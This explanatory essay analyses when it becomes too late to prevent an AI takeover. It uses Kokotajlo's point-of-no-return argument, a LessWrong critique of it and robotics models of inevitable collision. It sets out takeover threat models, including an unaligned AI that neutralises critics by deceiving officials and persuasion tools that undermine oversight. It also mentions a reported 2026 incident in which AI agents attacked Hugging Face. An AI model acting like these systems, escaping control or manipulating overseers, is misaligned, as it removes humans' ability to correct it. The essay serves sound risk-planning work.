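# Points of no return for human control over AI, and how they depend on the available interventions

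## What a claim about a point of no return says

In discussions of risk from artificial intelligence (AI), a point of no return is the time after which a given set of interventions has at most a negligible chance of preventing a given outcome. An intervention is any action that someone might take to prevent the outcome. The outcome people usually have in mind is an AI takeover, in which AI systems come to hold decisive power over the world against human wishes. AI forecasters spend much of their effort estimating when machines will match human experts, when they will transform the economy, and when they might seize power. A point of no return differs from these events because it can pass without anything visible happening, so the people who could have prevented the outcome may not notice that they no longer can.

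Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people planning around AI risk should shift their focus to "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He thought this day might come years before the milestones that forecasters usually discuss, such as the world economy doubling in four years or the first use of a superhuman AGI. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system with the broad range of abilities of a human mind. Kokotajlo published the short post on the web forum LessWrong on 21 October 2020. He is a former OpenAI researcher and, according to Semafor, now heads a research group called the AI Futures Project.

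Kokotajlo's definition concerns the "risk reducers", so a government or a large AI company could have a different date. The word "significantly" means that the group could still have some ability to reduce the risk after that day, and Kokotajlo did not specify how much. At the end of the post, he treats the date when it is too late to change direction as the date when the group has significantly less influence than it used to. In a follow-up from December 2020, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, he wrote of losing "most of our ability" to reduce the risk. A group that has lost most of its influence may still have enough left to be worth using, so the date of that loss is not quite the date when it is too late to change direction.

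In what Kokotajlo calls the obvious sense of "takeover", an AI or a group of AIs is firmly in political control of the world, gives humans orders and has a monopoly on violence. He claims that it may be too late before any AI has anything like that sort of power.

"Loss of control" is a broader term. It means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, though people disagree about whether it still counts if humans later regain control. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) likely attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then moved to contain them, according to its own report on the incident. 80,000 Hours titled one chapter of its 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, "The Hugging Face hack demonstrates real-world loss of control". In that usage,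 humans can lose control of some systems for a few days and carry on. A takeover is a worldwide loss of control, which may or may not be reversible. A claim about a point of no return is therefore unclear until its author says which of these outcomes it is about.

### What the earlier date is for

Kokotajlo wrote the post because people choosing a career kept asking him about AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach some level of power), and he kept repeating the same explanation. If timelines are short, a career plan that takes long to produce results is a bad idea, because the results may come too late. He wanted to correct how people understood "too late" in this argument.

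Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover is coming in 2040 and that the point of no return is 2033, from which time nobody working on AI risk can do much about it. A student starting out in 2027 expects to need eight years, for a doctorate and then for a position with some influence, before her work reduces the risk at all. If she plans around the takeover date, she will think she has five years to spare, but 2035 is two years after the point of no return. Her eight years would do little to prevent the takeover, though they may be worth something to her in other ways. For her plan to make sense, she would have had to start by 2025. She would do better with a plan that reduces the risk sooner, even if it looks less impressive.

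The eight years are the lead time, the time between deciding on an intervention and its taking effect. Lead time makes "the point of no return" ambiguous even in this simple case. It could mean 2033, the deadline for work to take effect, or 2025, the deadline for starting this particular plan. For the same takeover, the deadline for starting a plan that needs only two years is 2031.

Nobody knows the date in advance, so a real student would work with probabilities. Kokotajlo added in a note to the post that AI is not the only thing that could end her chance to have an effect, and that a decision such as whether to go to graduate school should also take account of nuclear war, pandemics and so on. Forecasts of AI progress bear only on the points of no return that AI would cause.

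The same reasoning applies to states. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what its members think should happen. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems would improve AI faster and faster. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people work on making it safe and keep the whole process reversible. The plan is meant to avoid passing a point of no return, so the two governments would have to know, at least roughly, where that point lies and what could still be undone at each stage.

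### Three ways of being too late

Kokotajlo's 2020 post briefly describes three situations in which no AI rules anything but it is already too late. What has changed differs a good deal between them, so it helps to ask which action has become impossible in each, and why.

The first is the closest to the classic story about dangerous AI. A superhuman AGI exists that acts as an agent and pursues goals in the world, but its makers have kept it "in its box", unable to act outside. Nobody knows how to align it, meaning how to give it goals that its makers would endorse, and other developers are about to have their own version. The makers can keep their own AGI boxed, but they cannot get everyone else to do the same, because convincing the others of the danger would take longer than the others need to build and release a system. They also cannot use a safe AGI against the dangerous ones, because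 nobody knows how to make one, so they could only use their own unaligned AGI. Kokotajlo therefore considers the point of no return already passed at this stage, even if the actual conquest takes years.

There isn't enough time to take one route or enough knowledge to take the other. The box is the only thing in the story that still works, but it doesn't matter much.

In his follow-up, Kokotajlo argues that an unaligned AI could need even less. It only has to neutralise its opposition, not beat an army, because delay then works in its favour, and the opposition he has in mind is a few researchers and bloggers. If the safety method that produced the system was defective, many respected people will still be telling the authorities that the method worked and that the critics are paranoid, and the system has only to back them up. In one variant the AGI costs $10,000 per hour of thinking, too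 expensive for it to change the economy much, but it is clever enough to win this argument. The intervention lost here is an order for further safeguards, because the officials who could give it remain in office with all their formal powers but see no reason to use them.

In the second of the original post's three examples, the danger comes from many weak and narrow AI systems, each good at a limited range of tasks, and not from a single machine. These systems have spread through the economy and are starting to drive a slow takeoff, a gradual acceleration of AI progress. Their capabilities improve much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. The obvious remedies would be to slow the growth in capabilities or to keep AI systems out of positions of power, but both have become politically impossible because too many people are making too much money. Kokotajlo imagines the people trying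 to reduce AI risk wishing they had done more safety research earlier, or built a political movement when there was less opposition to it.

Nothing physical stands in the way in this case. Governments could pass the laws and companies could switch off the machines, but the people who want this cannot make it happen. Their two regrets are about different kinds of delay. Research takes time, and the systems are now getting further ahead of the researchers. A political movement also takes time, and every year of profits has made one harder to build. "Impossible" may be the wrong word for the political task, because political opposition can weaken, for instance after an accident, whereas a missed rocket launch cannot be made good. Kokotajlo's verdict depends on assuming that the opposition will not weaken in time.

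In the third example, AI is not very capable except at persuasion. Persuasion tools have wrecked what he calls collective epistemology, roughly a society's ability to work out together what is true. Every subject has become tribal. Powerful factions have more money and data than the risk reducers, so they have better persuasion tools, and their ideas take up all the attention of the governments and AI projects that would have to act. The risk reducers can no longer get these people to take AI risk seriously. As in the second case, the means of acting still exist, but here the failure comes a step earlier, because arguments cannot reach the people who hold those means. The follow-up describes a milder version, in which a company or government project that already dismisses AI risk uses its own latest systems to win the debate.

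Kokotajlo adds an alternative ending to the third example, in which the damage is to the risk reducers themselves. Their community has fallen apart, or its members have become worse at finding the truth and workable plans. A clear-headed outsider might then see a good intervention that the community cannot see. By Kokotajlo's definition, the point of no return has passed because the group has lost its ability to reduce the risk, though the world outside the group may be as open to change as it was before.

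These examples are illustrations with limited value as evidence, because Kokotajlo stipulates in each story that the outcome can't be prevented. For instance, he writes that there "isn't enough time" to convince the rivals. The examples show that the point of no return could come well before the takeover, which is enough to support his argument about careers. They give no reason to think it will come early, or how early. In the follow-up, where he argues that economic growth is a poor guide to AI timelines, he lists several candidates for the day of the point of no return: when an advanced unaligned AI builds swarms of microscopic robots, when someone deploys it, when it finishes training, or years before that, when less advanced systems have sent things off course. He thought the first of these was too late to be likely, and added that the point of no return would probably be an extended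 period anyway.

### Dating a catastrophe by the time of action

Kokotajlo quotes the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who had said much the same about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. Ord made the remark in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, a podcast episode from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He was explaining his estimate of a one in six chance that humanity fails to get through this century with its potential intact. Some such failures might be hard to date. The effects of climate change, for example, arrive so late that humanity could be past the point of no return while everyone is still alive. Ord therefore looked at "the time of action", when people can still make a difference, and not at the date of the event itself.

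Ord gave an asteroid as a clear example. The critical moment is the last time at which anyone could have launched a mission to deflect it or started storing enough food. On Ord's definition, the existential catastrophe happens at that moment, when humanity loses its potential, even though the deaths come later. This is a stronger claim than Kokotajlo's, which is that the point of no return is the date a planner should care about.

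Any such claim needs a default course, meaning what would happen without the intervention. The asteroid's default course is simple, because the rock keeps to its orbit. The default is much harder to define in human affairs, as Ord found in the same conversation. His one-in-six estimate already allows for people recognizing the dangers and acting on them. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring the risks, he put the chance at about one in three. But he admitted that "business as usual" is hard to define, and he agreed with Koehler that it means roughly continuing present efforts, as opposed to making none. So on his figures, half of the one-in-three risk depends on efforts that one person might count as interventions and another as part of the default course.

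Even in the asteroid example, the point of no return depends on the available interventions. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that none of the deflection methods under discussion would work on an asteroid big enough to threaten extinction. An asteroid ten kilometres across has a thousand times the mass of one a single kilometre across, and is that much harder to push. With those methods, there is no deadline for launching a deflection mission against an asteroid of that size, though there is still a deadline for starting to store food. If an engineer invented a stronger method tomorrow, there would be a launch deadline too, even though the asteroid's path would not have changed.

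People do talk about the date of a point of no return as though it were fixed. DitchAI, an anonymous campaign site, has a clock counting down to October 9, 2027, and the clock shows every visitor the same time, regardless of their power to intervene. Kokotajlo's definition includes a "we", but a commenter under his post still objected that he was mistaking a feature of somebody's planning for a feature of the world. If the date is fixed, the task is to discover it and act before it arrives. But there may be no date to discover until someone has specified what counts as an intervention, who could carry it out and how much they know.

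## The falling ball: why the date depends on the means of intervening

The commenter's argument starts with a falling 1 kg ball that gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. When it becomes too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground depends on how someone would stop it. For example, a weak net has to catch the ball earlier than a strong one does.

The comment is part of LessWrong's yearly review, in which readers reassess older posts. The critic accepted the practical lesson of Kokotajlo's post but complained that he wrote as if the point of no return existed independently of what anyone might do about it. The critic also wished someone had written about points of no return as a general topic in reasoning, with AI as one application among many.

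### Two nets

Suppose that someone drops the ball from 490 metres, and ignore air resistance. After t seconds its speed is 9.8t metres per second. Momentum is mass times speed, so a 1 kg ball has a momentum of 9.8t kg·m/s. Now suppose that a net can absorb a momentum of up to X and tears above that. It can catch the ball as long as 9.8t is no greater than X, and so the deadline is

t = X / 9.8 seconds.

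A net that can stop a momentum of 49 kg·m/s works for the first 5 seconds, during which the ball falls 122.5 metres. A net that can stop 98 kg·m/s works for the full 10 seconds until the ball reaches the ground, so its owner has no point of no return before the impact. Seven seconds after the drop, it is two seconds too late to use the weaker net, but the stronger one can still stop the same ball for another three seconds.

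Besides a net's strength, it matters how quickly and how high the crew can place it. If they need three seconds to swing the weaker net into place, they have to decide within two seconds of the drop. If they can't lift it off the ground, the ball will always reach it with a momentum of 98, so the weaker net was useless even before the drop. The ball matters too, since a 2 kg ball would halve both deadlines.

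The comment mistakenly gives the net's limit as a force, in kg·m/s². Gravity pulls on a 1 kg ball with the same force of 9.8 kg·m/s² throughout the fall, so a limit on that force would not pick out any moment. The comment's formula, X/9.8 seconds, only makes sense if X is a momentum. Real nets do have a limit on the force they can bear, but then the deadline also depends on how far the net stretches while it slows the ball. A net that can bear 1,000 newtons (a newton is 1 kg·m/s²) and stretch by one metre can stop this ball during about the first 4.5 seconds of its fall. If the net can stretch by two metres, the deadline moves to about 6.4 seconds. The critic's argument still holds after the correction, because the deadline still depends on the net.

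### Choosing a net by the date

The critic concluded that it would be odd to use the date to work out how strong a net to buy, because the date depends on the net. Suppose a buyer asks an expert when it will be too late, and the expert says five seconds after the drop. The expert must have assumed the 49 net. If the buyer then looks for a net that works for up to five seconds, he will choose the 49 net, the same one the expert assumed. Worse, if he can't be in position until the seventh second, he will give up, although a net that stops 68.6 would save the ball. He needed to know how the ball's momentum grows and how soon he could get there. From those two facts he could have worked out how strong the net had to be.

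Kokotajlo's readers could make this mistake about AI. He wrote for people choosing a career, and in a sense they are choosing a net. The student in the earlier illustration faces a point of no return in 2033, and her plan takes effect in 2035. The 2033 date already depends on a guess about what people working on AI risk, including people like her, will be able to do by then. If her eight years of work produced a safety method that could still prevent a takeover in 2036, then 2033 would be the wrong date for any group that included her.

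The circularity matters little for one student. A single career rarely changes what a whole field can do, so she can treat the field's date as roughly fixed and plan around it. The circularity matters much more for a foundation deciding what a thousand students will train in, or for a government deciding whether to give a regulator the power to shut down data centres. Their decisions can change which interventions are available, and therefore the date itself. If an adviser has worked out a date from the powers a government has today, that date is not a reason for the government to decide against new powers.

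### The mind projection charge and the replies

The critic called the mistake the mind projection fallacy, which means taking a feature of one's own reasoning for a feature of the world. The phrase comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who wrote on the foundations of probability, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, made it common there. For example, when someone flips a coin and covers it, the coin is already lying one way or the other. If you say the chance of heads is one half, that number describes how little you know, and a person who had peeked would rightly give a different one. People on LessWrong often describe the fallacy as confusing a map with the territory it depicts. In those terms, the critic was saying that Kokotajlo had placed in the territory something that exists only on a planner's map.

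Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with the substance of the comment. He conceded that his post might have given the impression that the point of no return is an objective fact about the world, but said he had not believed that. He added that the post does make the date relative to a "we", which can be a group or even a single person, whose present influence could shrink drastically.

The critic was wary of this answer, thinking that an author who had grasped the issue would have anticipated the objection and could point to the sentence that dealt with it. A third commenter offered the post's first sentence, which explains the point of no return by what "we AI risk reducers" can do. The critic was still dissatisfied, mainly because influence over real events seemed too complicated to have a usefully identifiable point of no return, and because the post talks about the point as if it were an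 event. Kokotajlo thought a paragraph or two on maps and territories would not have improved the post much, since most readers already knew the distinction, but he was willing to label the idea a toy model if the post got further in the review.

Kokotajlo and his defender have the stronger argument about the wording of the definition. An ability is always somebody's ability to do something, so a date defined by the loss of an ability depends on who the people are and what means they have. But the "we" in the definition settles less than he suggests. The critic's parody, in which "we ball risk reducers" lose the ability to save the ball, also has a "we", and the date is still unclear. Naming the people settles the date only if it also settles what they can do. The group might have only the net it owns today, or it might have any net it could buy before the ball lands. The post doesn't specify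 which, and its title, which begins with "The date", encourages readers to think there is only one date.

His other defence, that none of this was very relevant to his argument, is nearly right. Planners who look at the takeover date will overestimate how much time they have, but only if their means of intervening stop working before the takeover. The weaker net meets this condition, but the stronger one can save the ball until it touches the ground. So even the claim in the post's title depends on the means of intervening. The claim is safe for most of the interventions people discuss, because few of them would still work in the last hour before a takeover, but an emergency shutdown that did work then would make it false.

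### Whether the date is a matter of opinion

A net that can absorb at most 49 kg·m/s of momentum has a deadline of five seconds, whatever anyone believes. If someone sincerely believes the deadline is eight seconds and brings the net in after seven, the ball will tear through it. The two nets have different deadlines, but their owners can agree on both deadlines and on everything else.

The example supports a narrower claim than the word "map" suggests. A quantity is relational if it has a value only once something else is specified, and subjective if its value depends on what somebody believes or prefers. Many relational quantities aren't subjective. The latest time to leave for the airport is different for someone with a car and someone who has to take the bus, but either will miss the plane if they leave too late, whatever they believe. Speed is also relational without being subjective.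 A ball moving at 49 metres per second relative to the ground is stationary relative to a camera falling beside it.

Later in the exchange the critic made the stronger claim that an actual takeover is a physical event whose date a future historian could record exactly, while the date of the point of no return is "massively 'subjective' depending on further assumptions" and can't be expressed as a single timestamp. It's true that no single timestamp could express it, but depending on further assumptions makes the date relational rather than subjective. The ball has no single timestamp either, yet the historian could write down X/9.8, which gives the right answer for every net.

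The critic also overstates the contrast with the takeover. The critic's example, in which tiny robots take the Earth apart, would be easy enough to date. A political takeover is harder to date, because AI systems hold decisive power when nobody can overturn it, and that again depends on what people can do and with what means.

To show that the date is subjective, the critic would need a further premise. One of several candidates concerns chance. The ball either tears the net or doesn't, but with AI, people ask whether the chance of preventing a takeover has become negligible. On Jaynes's view of probability, a chance expresses what someone knows, as with the covered coin. Two well-informed planners with the same powers could then put the point of no return in different years without either making a reasoning error. This premise would make the date depend on the planner's mind, but it is controversial,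 and the falling ball doesn't support it because nothing about the ball is uncertain.

An action might also count as available only if the planner knows about it. Suppose there is a 98 net in a shed and the crew has never looked inside. Their deadline is five seconds if only known nets count, and ten if the net in the shed counts too. One participant in the thread gave an extreme example of counting unknown actions. Someone "could" always type in the source code of a friendly AI, so it would never be too late. Hardly anyone would call this an option, because the person typing would have no idea which keys to press. But even if only known nets count, whether the crew has looked in the shed is a matter of fact. An outsider could find that out and calculate the crew's deadline, and the crew could get their own deadline wrong.

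The premise closest to the critic's own words is about causal models. Everyone uses the same law for a falling ball. For influence over the future, the critic expects a range of increasingly detailed models, which may give different answers about what would have happened under a different plan. However, the critic also says that the more detailed models take more effort to learn and allow more advanced planning. If so, they are more accurate models of the same world, and a planner with a crude one has a rough estimate of the date, much as a forecaster with a crude model of the atmosphere has a rough estimate of tomorrow's rain. The date would be subjective only if the models kept giving different answers and there were no fact about which was right. The critic doesn't argue for that, and it would be a large claim about counterfactuals in general, with consequences far beyond AI.

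People choose which net to ask about based on their purpose, but their purpose doesn't affect the answer. An engineer may want to know about nets that nobody has built yet, while a crew in the field wants to know about the one on the truck.

The ball is also simpler than most cases because its net stays the same throughout the fall. Suppose instead that the crew is sewing a second layer onto the weaker net and will finish six seconds into the fall, raising its limit from 49 to 98. Half a second before they finish, the ball has a momentum of 53.9, more than the net can take. The crew can still save the ball by finishing the second layer, although the point of no return has passed if only the current net counts. Political will can change in the same way. A commenter on *AI timelines and points of no return* pointed out that governments may lack the will to switch off powerful AI systems today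 but find it later, and asked in what sense there would then be a point of no return. If the means of intervening include a revival of political will, the point has not passed as long as that revival could still come in time, but it may already have passed if they include only the will governments have now.

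## A formal definition: states, interventions and chances

Engineers who plan robots' movements face the falling-ball problem in practice. A moving robot can be touching nothing and still be certain to crash, so checking that its path is clear right now isn't enough. The engineers had to define the situations a robot must never get into, and their definitions specify what most discussions of AI leave open.

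### States from which a crash is certain

The roboticist Steven LaValle, in *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of his textbook on planning, describes a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but nothing it does now will prevent the crash. The region of inevitable collision is the set of all states like this one. A state is everything about the robot that matters for its future motion, in this case its position and velocity. In symbols, slightly simplified:

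X_ric = { x(0) : for every plan ũ in U∞ there is a time t > 0 at which x(t) is in X_obs }

X_obs is the set of states in which the robot is in collision. A plan ũ is a schedule of all actions from now on, and x(t) is the state the robot reaches at time t if it follows the plan. U∞ contains every endless plan that uses only actions from U, the set of permitted actions. U represents the available means of intervening. The plans have to be endless because otherwise a plan could count as avoiding a collision just by ending before it happened.

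LaValle's vehicle would have to decelerate at about 193 m/s², almost twenty times the acceleration of gravity, to stop within two metres. No vehicle has brakes that strong, so he can call the vehicle doomed without specifying U. He does specify U in his next example, where a particle of mass 1 moves along a line and its motor can push it with a force between −1 and 1. From speed v the particle needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so any state closer than that to an obstacle ahead is in the region. If the motor could push with a force of up to 2, the distance would be v²/4, and the same particle at the same speed could get twice as close to the obstacle before it was doomed.

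The region can begin far from any obstacle. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane flying into a cave whose corridors are so complicated that it can't avoid hitting a wall. The region includes every state inside the cave, and every state outside from which the plane can no longer avoid flying in. A robot with no momentum enters the region only when it touches an obstacle.

*Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) introduced the name most roboticists now use for the idea, and it included moving obstacles. Bekris's *Avoiding Inevitable Collision States* defines a state as an inevitable collision state, given a set of plans P and the obstacles O(t), if every plan in P leads to a collision at some time. Bekris also assumes that the planner knows where each obstacle will go.

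The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin approached the problem from the safe side. His viability kernel, as Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, describe it, contains the starting states from which at least one course of events stays within the constraints forever. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, in *Viability Kernel Approximation*, give the formula:

Viab(K) = { x in K : there is a u in U such that φ(t, x, u) is in K for all t ≥ 0 }

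K is the set of acceptable states, U is the set of permitted controls, and φ(t, x, u) is the state at time t after starting from x under the control u. If K is the set of collision-free states, every state in K is either an inevitable collision state, from which every permitted control eventually leads to a collision, or in the kernel, because some permitted control never does.

Aubin's definition isn't specific to robots. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies it to a lake beside farmland, where the lake must not become eutrophic (choked by excess nutrients) and farming must remain sustainable. From a state outside the kernel, even the most severe control can't keep both constraints satisfied. The paper claims this only for a particular set of parameters, constraints and controls.

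### A car and a wall

These definitions sort states into doomed and safe, but they don't give a date for the point of no return. To find it, we have to follow the default course until it enters the doomed region.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 100 metres away, and by default the driver does nothing. It will hit the wall after 5 seconds. A car that brakes at a constant rate a needs v²/2a metres to stop. With brakes that slow it at 4 m/s², that is 400/8 = 50 metres, so the driver has to brake within the first 50 metres, or 2.5 seconds. With brakes that slow it at 8 m/s², the car needs only 25 metres, so the driver can wait up to 3.75 seconds. After 3 seconds without braking, a car with the weaker brakes is certain to crash, while one with the stronger brakes can still stop from the same position and speed.

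The point of no return also depends on the default course. If the driver is accelerating at 2 m/s² instead of holding a steady speed, the weaker brakes can stop the car before the wall only if they are applied within about 1.55 seconds.

Traffic engineers have names for these quantities. The review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen et al., 2021) distinguishes the time to collision, which is 5 seconds in the first version of the example, from the time to manoeuvre, the latest moment at which a particular manoeuvre still avoids the collision. The time to react is the latest such moment over a whole set M of manoeuvres, for example braking, steering and accelerating hard. M is an intervention set, and the engineer has to choose it before calculating the time to react. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which describes a design for automated vehicles, also makes the default course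 explicit. It defines a "last safe intervention time" as the time left before the vehicle has to make an emergency response if it keeps to its current trajectory until then.

### From certainty to chances

Nobody expects to know for certain whether a plan would prevent an AI takeover, so the definition has to allow for chances. The chance of avoidance from a state x is

C(x) = the maximum, over all plans π built from the intervention set A, of P(the outcome is avoided, given x and π).

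The probability P comes from the planner's model of how the world behaves and what each action would cause. The plans include doing nothing, and they can be conditional, such as waiting for a test result and shutting a system down if the result is bad. Control theorists use the same formula. In *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014), the maximal safety probability is the highest probability, over all policies, that the system stays within a safe set for a given number of steps. (Strictly, it is a supremum, because with infinitely many policies there may be no best one.) In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues introduced a probabilistic counterpart of the inevitable collision state for robots moving through crowds.

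The point of no return is then the first time on the default course after which C stays at or below a threshold. Suppose the driver in the first version of the example thinks there is a 70% chance that the road is dry and the car will brake at 8 m/s², and a 30% chance that it is wet and the car will brake at only 4 m/s². The chance of avoidance is 100% for the first 2.5 seconds, then 70% until 3.75 seconds, and zero after that. The point of no return is therefore 3.75 seconds away with a threshold of 1% and 2.5 seconds away with a threshold of 80%.

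Control engineers generally work near the top of this scale. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) defines a set of states from which an agent can stay safe with a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated risk. Outside that set, no policy can reach that probability, but one may come close. So when an engineer says that a system has left its safe set, it may not be too late to keep the system safe.

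The word "stays" is in the definition because luck can raise the chance of avoidance. If the default course is fully predictable, the chance can never rise along it, because anything that would work later is already available now as a plan to wait and then do it. But suppose the car's weaker brakes are frozen and have a 5% chance of thawing two seconds from now. The chance of avoidance starts at 5%. If the brakes thaw, it jumps to 100% and stays there until 2.5 seconds. With a threshold of 10%, the point of no return is 2.5 seconds if the brakes thaw, but if they don't, it was already too late at the start. During the first two seconds, the driver can say only that it is probably too late.

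The outcome also needs a time limit. Suppose the risk of disaster is one in a thousand each year and nobody can reduce it. The chance of avoiding disaster is about 90% over a century, less than one in 20,000 over 10,000 years, and zero over an unlimited future. If the outcome is "an AI takeover at any time in the future", a small yearly risk that never goes away is enough to make it too late from the start.

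### Why more options never bring the date forward

Let A and B be intervention sets, where B contains everything in A and at least one other intervention. The outcome, model, default course and threshold are the same for both.

1. Every plan built from A is also a plan built from B, because nobody has to use the extra options.
2. So from any state, the best plan built from B has at least as high a chance of success as the best plan built from A.
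3. Take any time after which the chance with B stays at or below the threshold. The chance with A is never higher, so it stays at or below the threshold too.
4. Therefore the point of no return for A has arrived by the time the point of no return for B arrives. Adding options can postpone the date or leave it where it was, but it can't bring it forward.

Bekris uses the version of this result without probabilities. If Γ is a subset of the manoeuvres in P, every state that is doomed given P is also doomed given Γ, because a state is doomed only when every manoeuvre in the set fails from that state.

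Combining options can also leave more time to act than any one of them would alone. Suppose the car with the 4 m/s² brakes has a second brake that slows it by 2 m/s². On its own, the second brake needs the full 100 metres, so the driver would have to use it immediately. Together, the two brakes slow the car by 6 m/s² and stop it in 33.3 metres, so the driver can wait about 3.3 seconds. Someone who worked out a deadline for each brake separately and took the later one would get 2.5 seconds. An analyst who assesses AI policies one at a time can make the same mistake, for example if export controls and a treaty would each fail alone but succeed together.

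It also follows that a coalition that can act as one never has an earlier point of no return than a member does, as long as the two share a model and the coalition could still do whatever that member could have done alone.

The proof doesn't show that more powers always help the planner, because it applies only when a new power leaves the default course unchanged. Suppose a government gains the legal power to shut down data centres, and AI companies respond by moving theirs abroad before the government uses it. This changes the default course, and the government's date may come earlier than it would have without the law. The formula also assumes that the planner picks the best plan available. A planner overwhelmed by options could choose badly and do worse with a longer list.

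### Deciding in time

The driver can't brake at the moment of deciding. The last moment to decide is the last moment to act minus the lead time. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), a paper about the safety of automated driving, puts the reaction time of an average human driver at between 0.6 and 1 second and that of its own automated planner at 0.2 seconds. For the car travelling at a steady speed, this gives:

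| Brakes | Last moment to brake | Last moment to decide, 1 s reaction | Last moment to decide, 0.2 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 2.5 s | 1.5 s | 2.3 s |
| 8 m/s² | 3.75 s | 2.75 s | 3.55 s |

When options have different lead times, the planner may have to choose one option earlier than another even though it would still work if it took effect later. Suppose that the stronger brakes take 2 seconds to engage and the weaker ones 0.2 seconds. The driver would have to choose the stronger brakes within 1.75 seconds but could wait up to 2.3 seconds to choose the weaker ones. Similarly, a treaty that would still prevent an AI takeover if it came into force very late may take so many years to negotiate that governments have to start on it before anything else.

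Lead time, the delay between deciding to act and the action taking effect, is easy to count twice or leave out. If each plan in the intervention set includes its own delay, the chance of avoidance already accounts for lead time, and the point of no return is a deadline for deciding. If the plans start when the action takes effect, the deadline for deciding is earlier than the point of no return by the lead time. *On determining the point of no return in climate change* (van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues, 2017) separates two delays. After a decision to act, it takes time to begin cutting emissions, for technological, social, economic and institutional reasons, and then more time before the concentration of greenhouse gases starts to fall. The paper's general definition dates the point of no return by the year in which the concentration starts to fall, so a government that treated it as the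 last year for a decision would be too late by the sum of both delays.

### What a date has to come with

A point of no return therefore depends on five inputs: the outcome, the intervention set, the planner, the planner's model and the threshold. A date given without these inputs is incomplete. The default course comes from the model, and the lead times are part of the interventions.

Van Zalinge and colleagues use nearly the same list. They define the point of no return for a given emissions scenario, range of acceptable temperatures, required probability and collection of ways to cut emissions. They leave out the planner and assume that somebody can make the steepest cut.

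With AI, it is harder to leave the planner out of the definition, because the available interventions depend on who is planning. A single company treats its rivals' behaviour as part of the model, something to predict. Two governments acting together, as in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, can agree to change some of that behaviour, so that part belongs to their intervention set.

The outcome also needs to be specified more carefully than it usually is. LaValle describes a car that can't reverse out of a dead-end alley. It can stop, so it isn't in the region of inevitable collision, but it will never get out. Similarly, a world that could prevent an AI takeover only by permanently halting AI development wouldn't have passed the point of no return for a takeover, but it would have passed the one for losing whatever benefits advanced AI could have brought.

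"After 2033 it will be too late to stop an AI takeover" could mean many things. A complete version might say that, according to a named model, no plan the US government could begin after 2033 under its present legal powers would have more than a 1% chance of preventing an AI takeover before 2100. People can then disagree about the model or point out that Congress could change those powers.

### Why the region is usually out of reach

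LaValle warns that the region of inevitable collision is too complicated for planners to compute in practice, and that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a given state is in it. Bekris calls the exact calculation infeasible because it would require checking infinitely many plans, each of infinite length.

There has since been progress on much smaller problems. Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014), in *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, gave an algorithm for robots among stationary obstacles. *VBOC* (2023) presents a way to approximate the viability kernel of a robot arm. The difficulty grows quickly with the number of quantities that describe a state. Van Zalinge and colleagues note that the standard methods of viability theory had worked only for models with few such quantities, so they had to find another method for a detailed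 climate model. For AI, there is no agreed list of these quantities, let alone equations for how they change.

Roboticists rely on approximations, and the direction in which these err matters. One common method checks only a few manoeuvres, such as braking as hard as possible. If one of these avoids a collision, the state is safe, by the proof above. If none does, the state may still be safe, because an unchecked manoeuvre might work.

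Other shortcuts err in the opposite direction. Bekris describes one that can classify a doomed state as safe because it works out the doomed states for each obstacle separately and then pools them. A car might be able to avoid a lorry by swerving left and a cyclist by swerving right, yet be unable to avoid both. Kokotajlo's story of the boxed AGI has this structure, since the box does nothing about the rivals' systems. An analyst who found an answer to each danger separately could wrongly conclude that there was still time.

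Someone can show that it isn't too late, on their model, by finding one plan with a good chance of success against all the dangers together. To show that it is too late, they would have to rule out every plan, including those nobody has thought of.

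## Which interventions count as available

Which actions count as available determines how many plans someone has to rule out before saying that it is too late. Suppose that a dangerous AI system runs in a hundred data centres and people ask whether anyone can still switch it off. It is physically possible, since enough people with bolt cutters could cut the power to all of them in an afternoon. For the shutdown to be technically ready, someone also needs a list of the sites, a way to reach them all at once and a way to find copies elsewhere. A government that has all this may still refuse to order the shutdown.

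The set of available interventions can be defined in three ways. The broadest definition includes everything that is physically possible, a narrower one includes only what is technically ready, and the narrowest includes only what is technically ready and people are willing to do. Adding options never makes a point of no return come earlier, so the date based on willingness can't be later than the one based on technical readiness, which can't be later than the one based on physics. Two people who agree about the technology and the politics can still name dates decades apart if only one of them counts actions that nobody will take.

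### Where physics sets the limit

The case for an objective date is strongest when a law of nature limits every possible action. For example, nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon, the boundary around it, can get back out, not even light. A crew that has crossed it can't escape, whatever they know and however good their engine is, because relativity limits every engine in the same way. Their point of no return therefore doesn't depend on which interventions they have.

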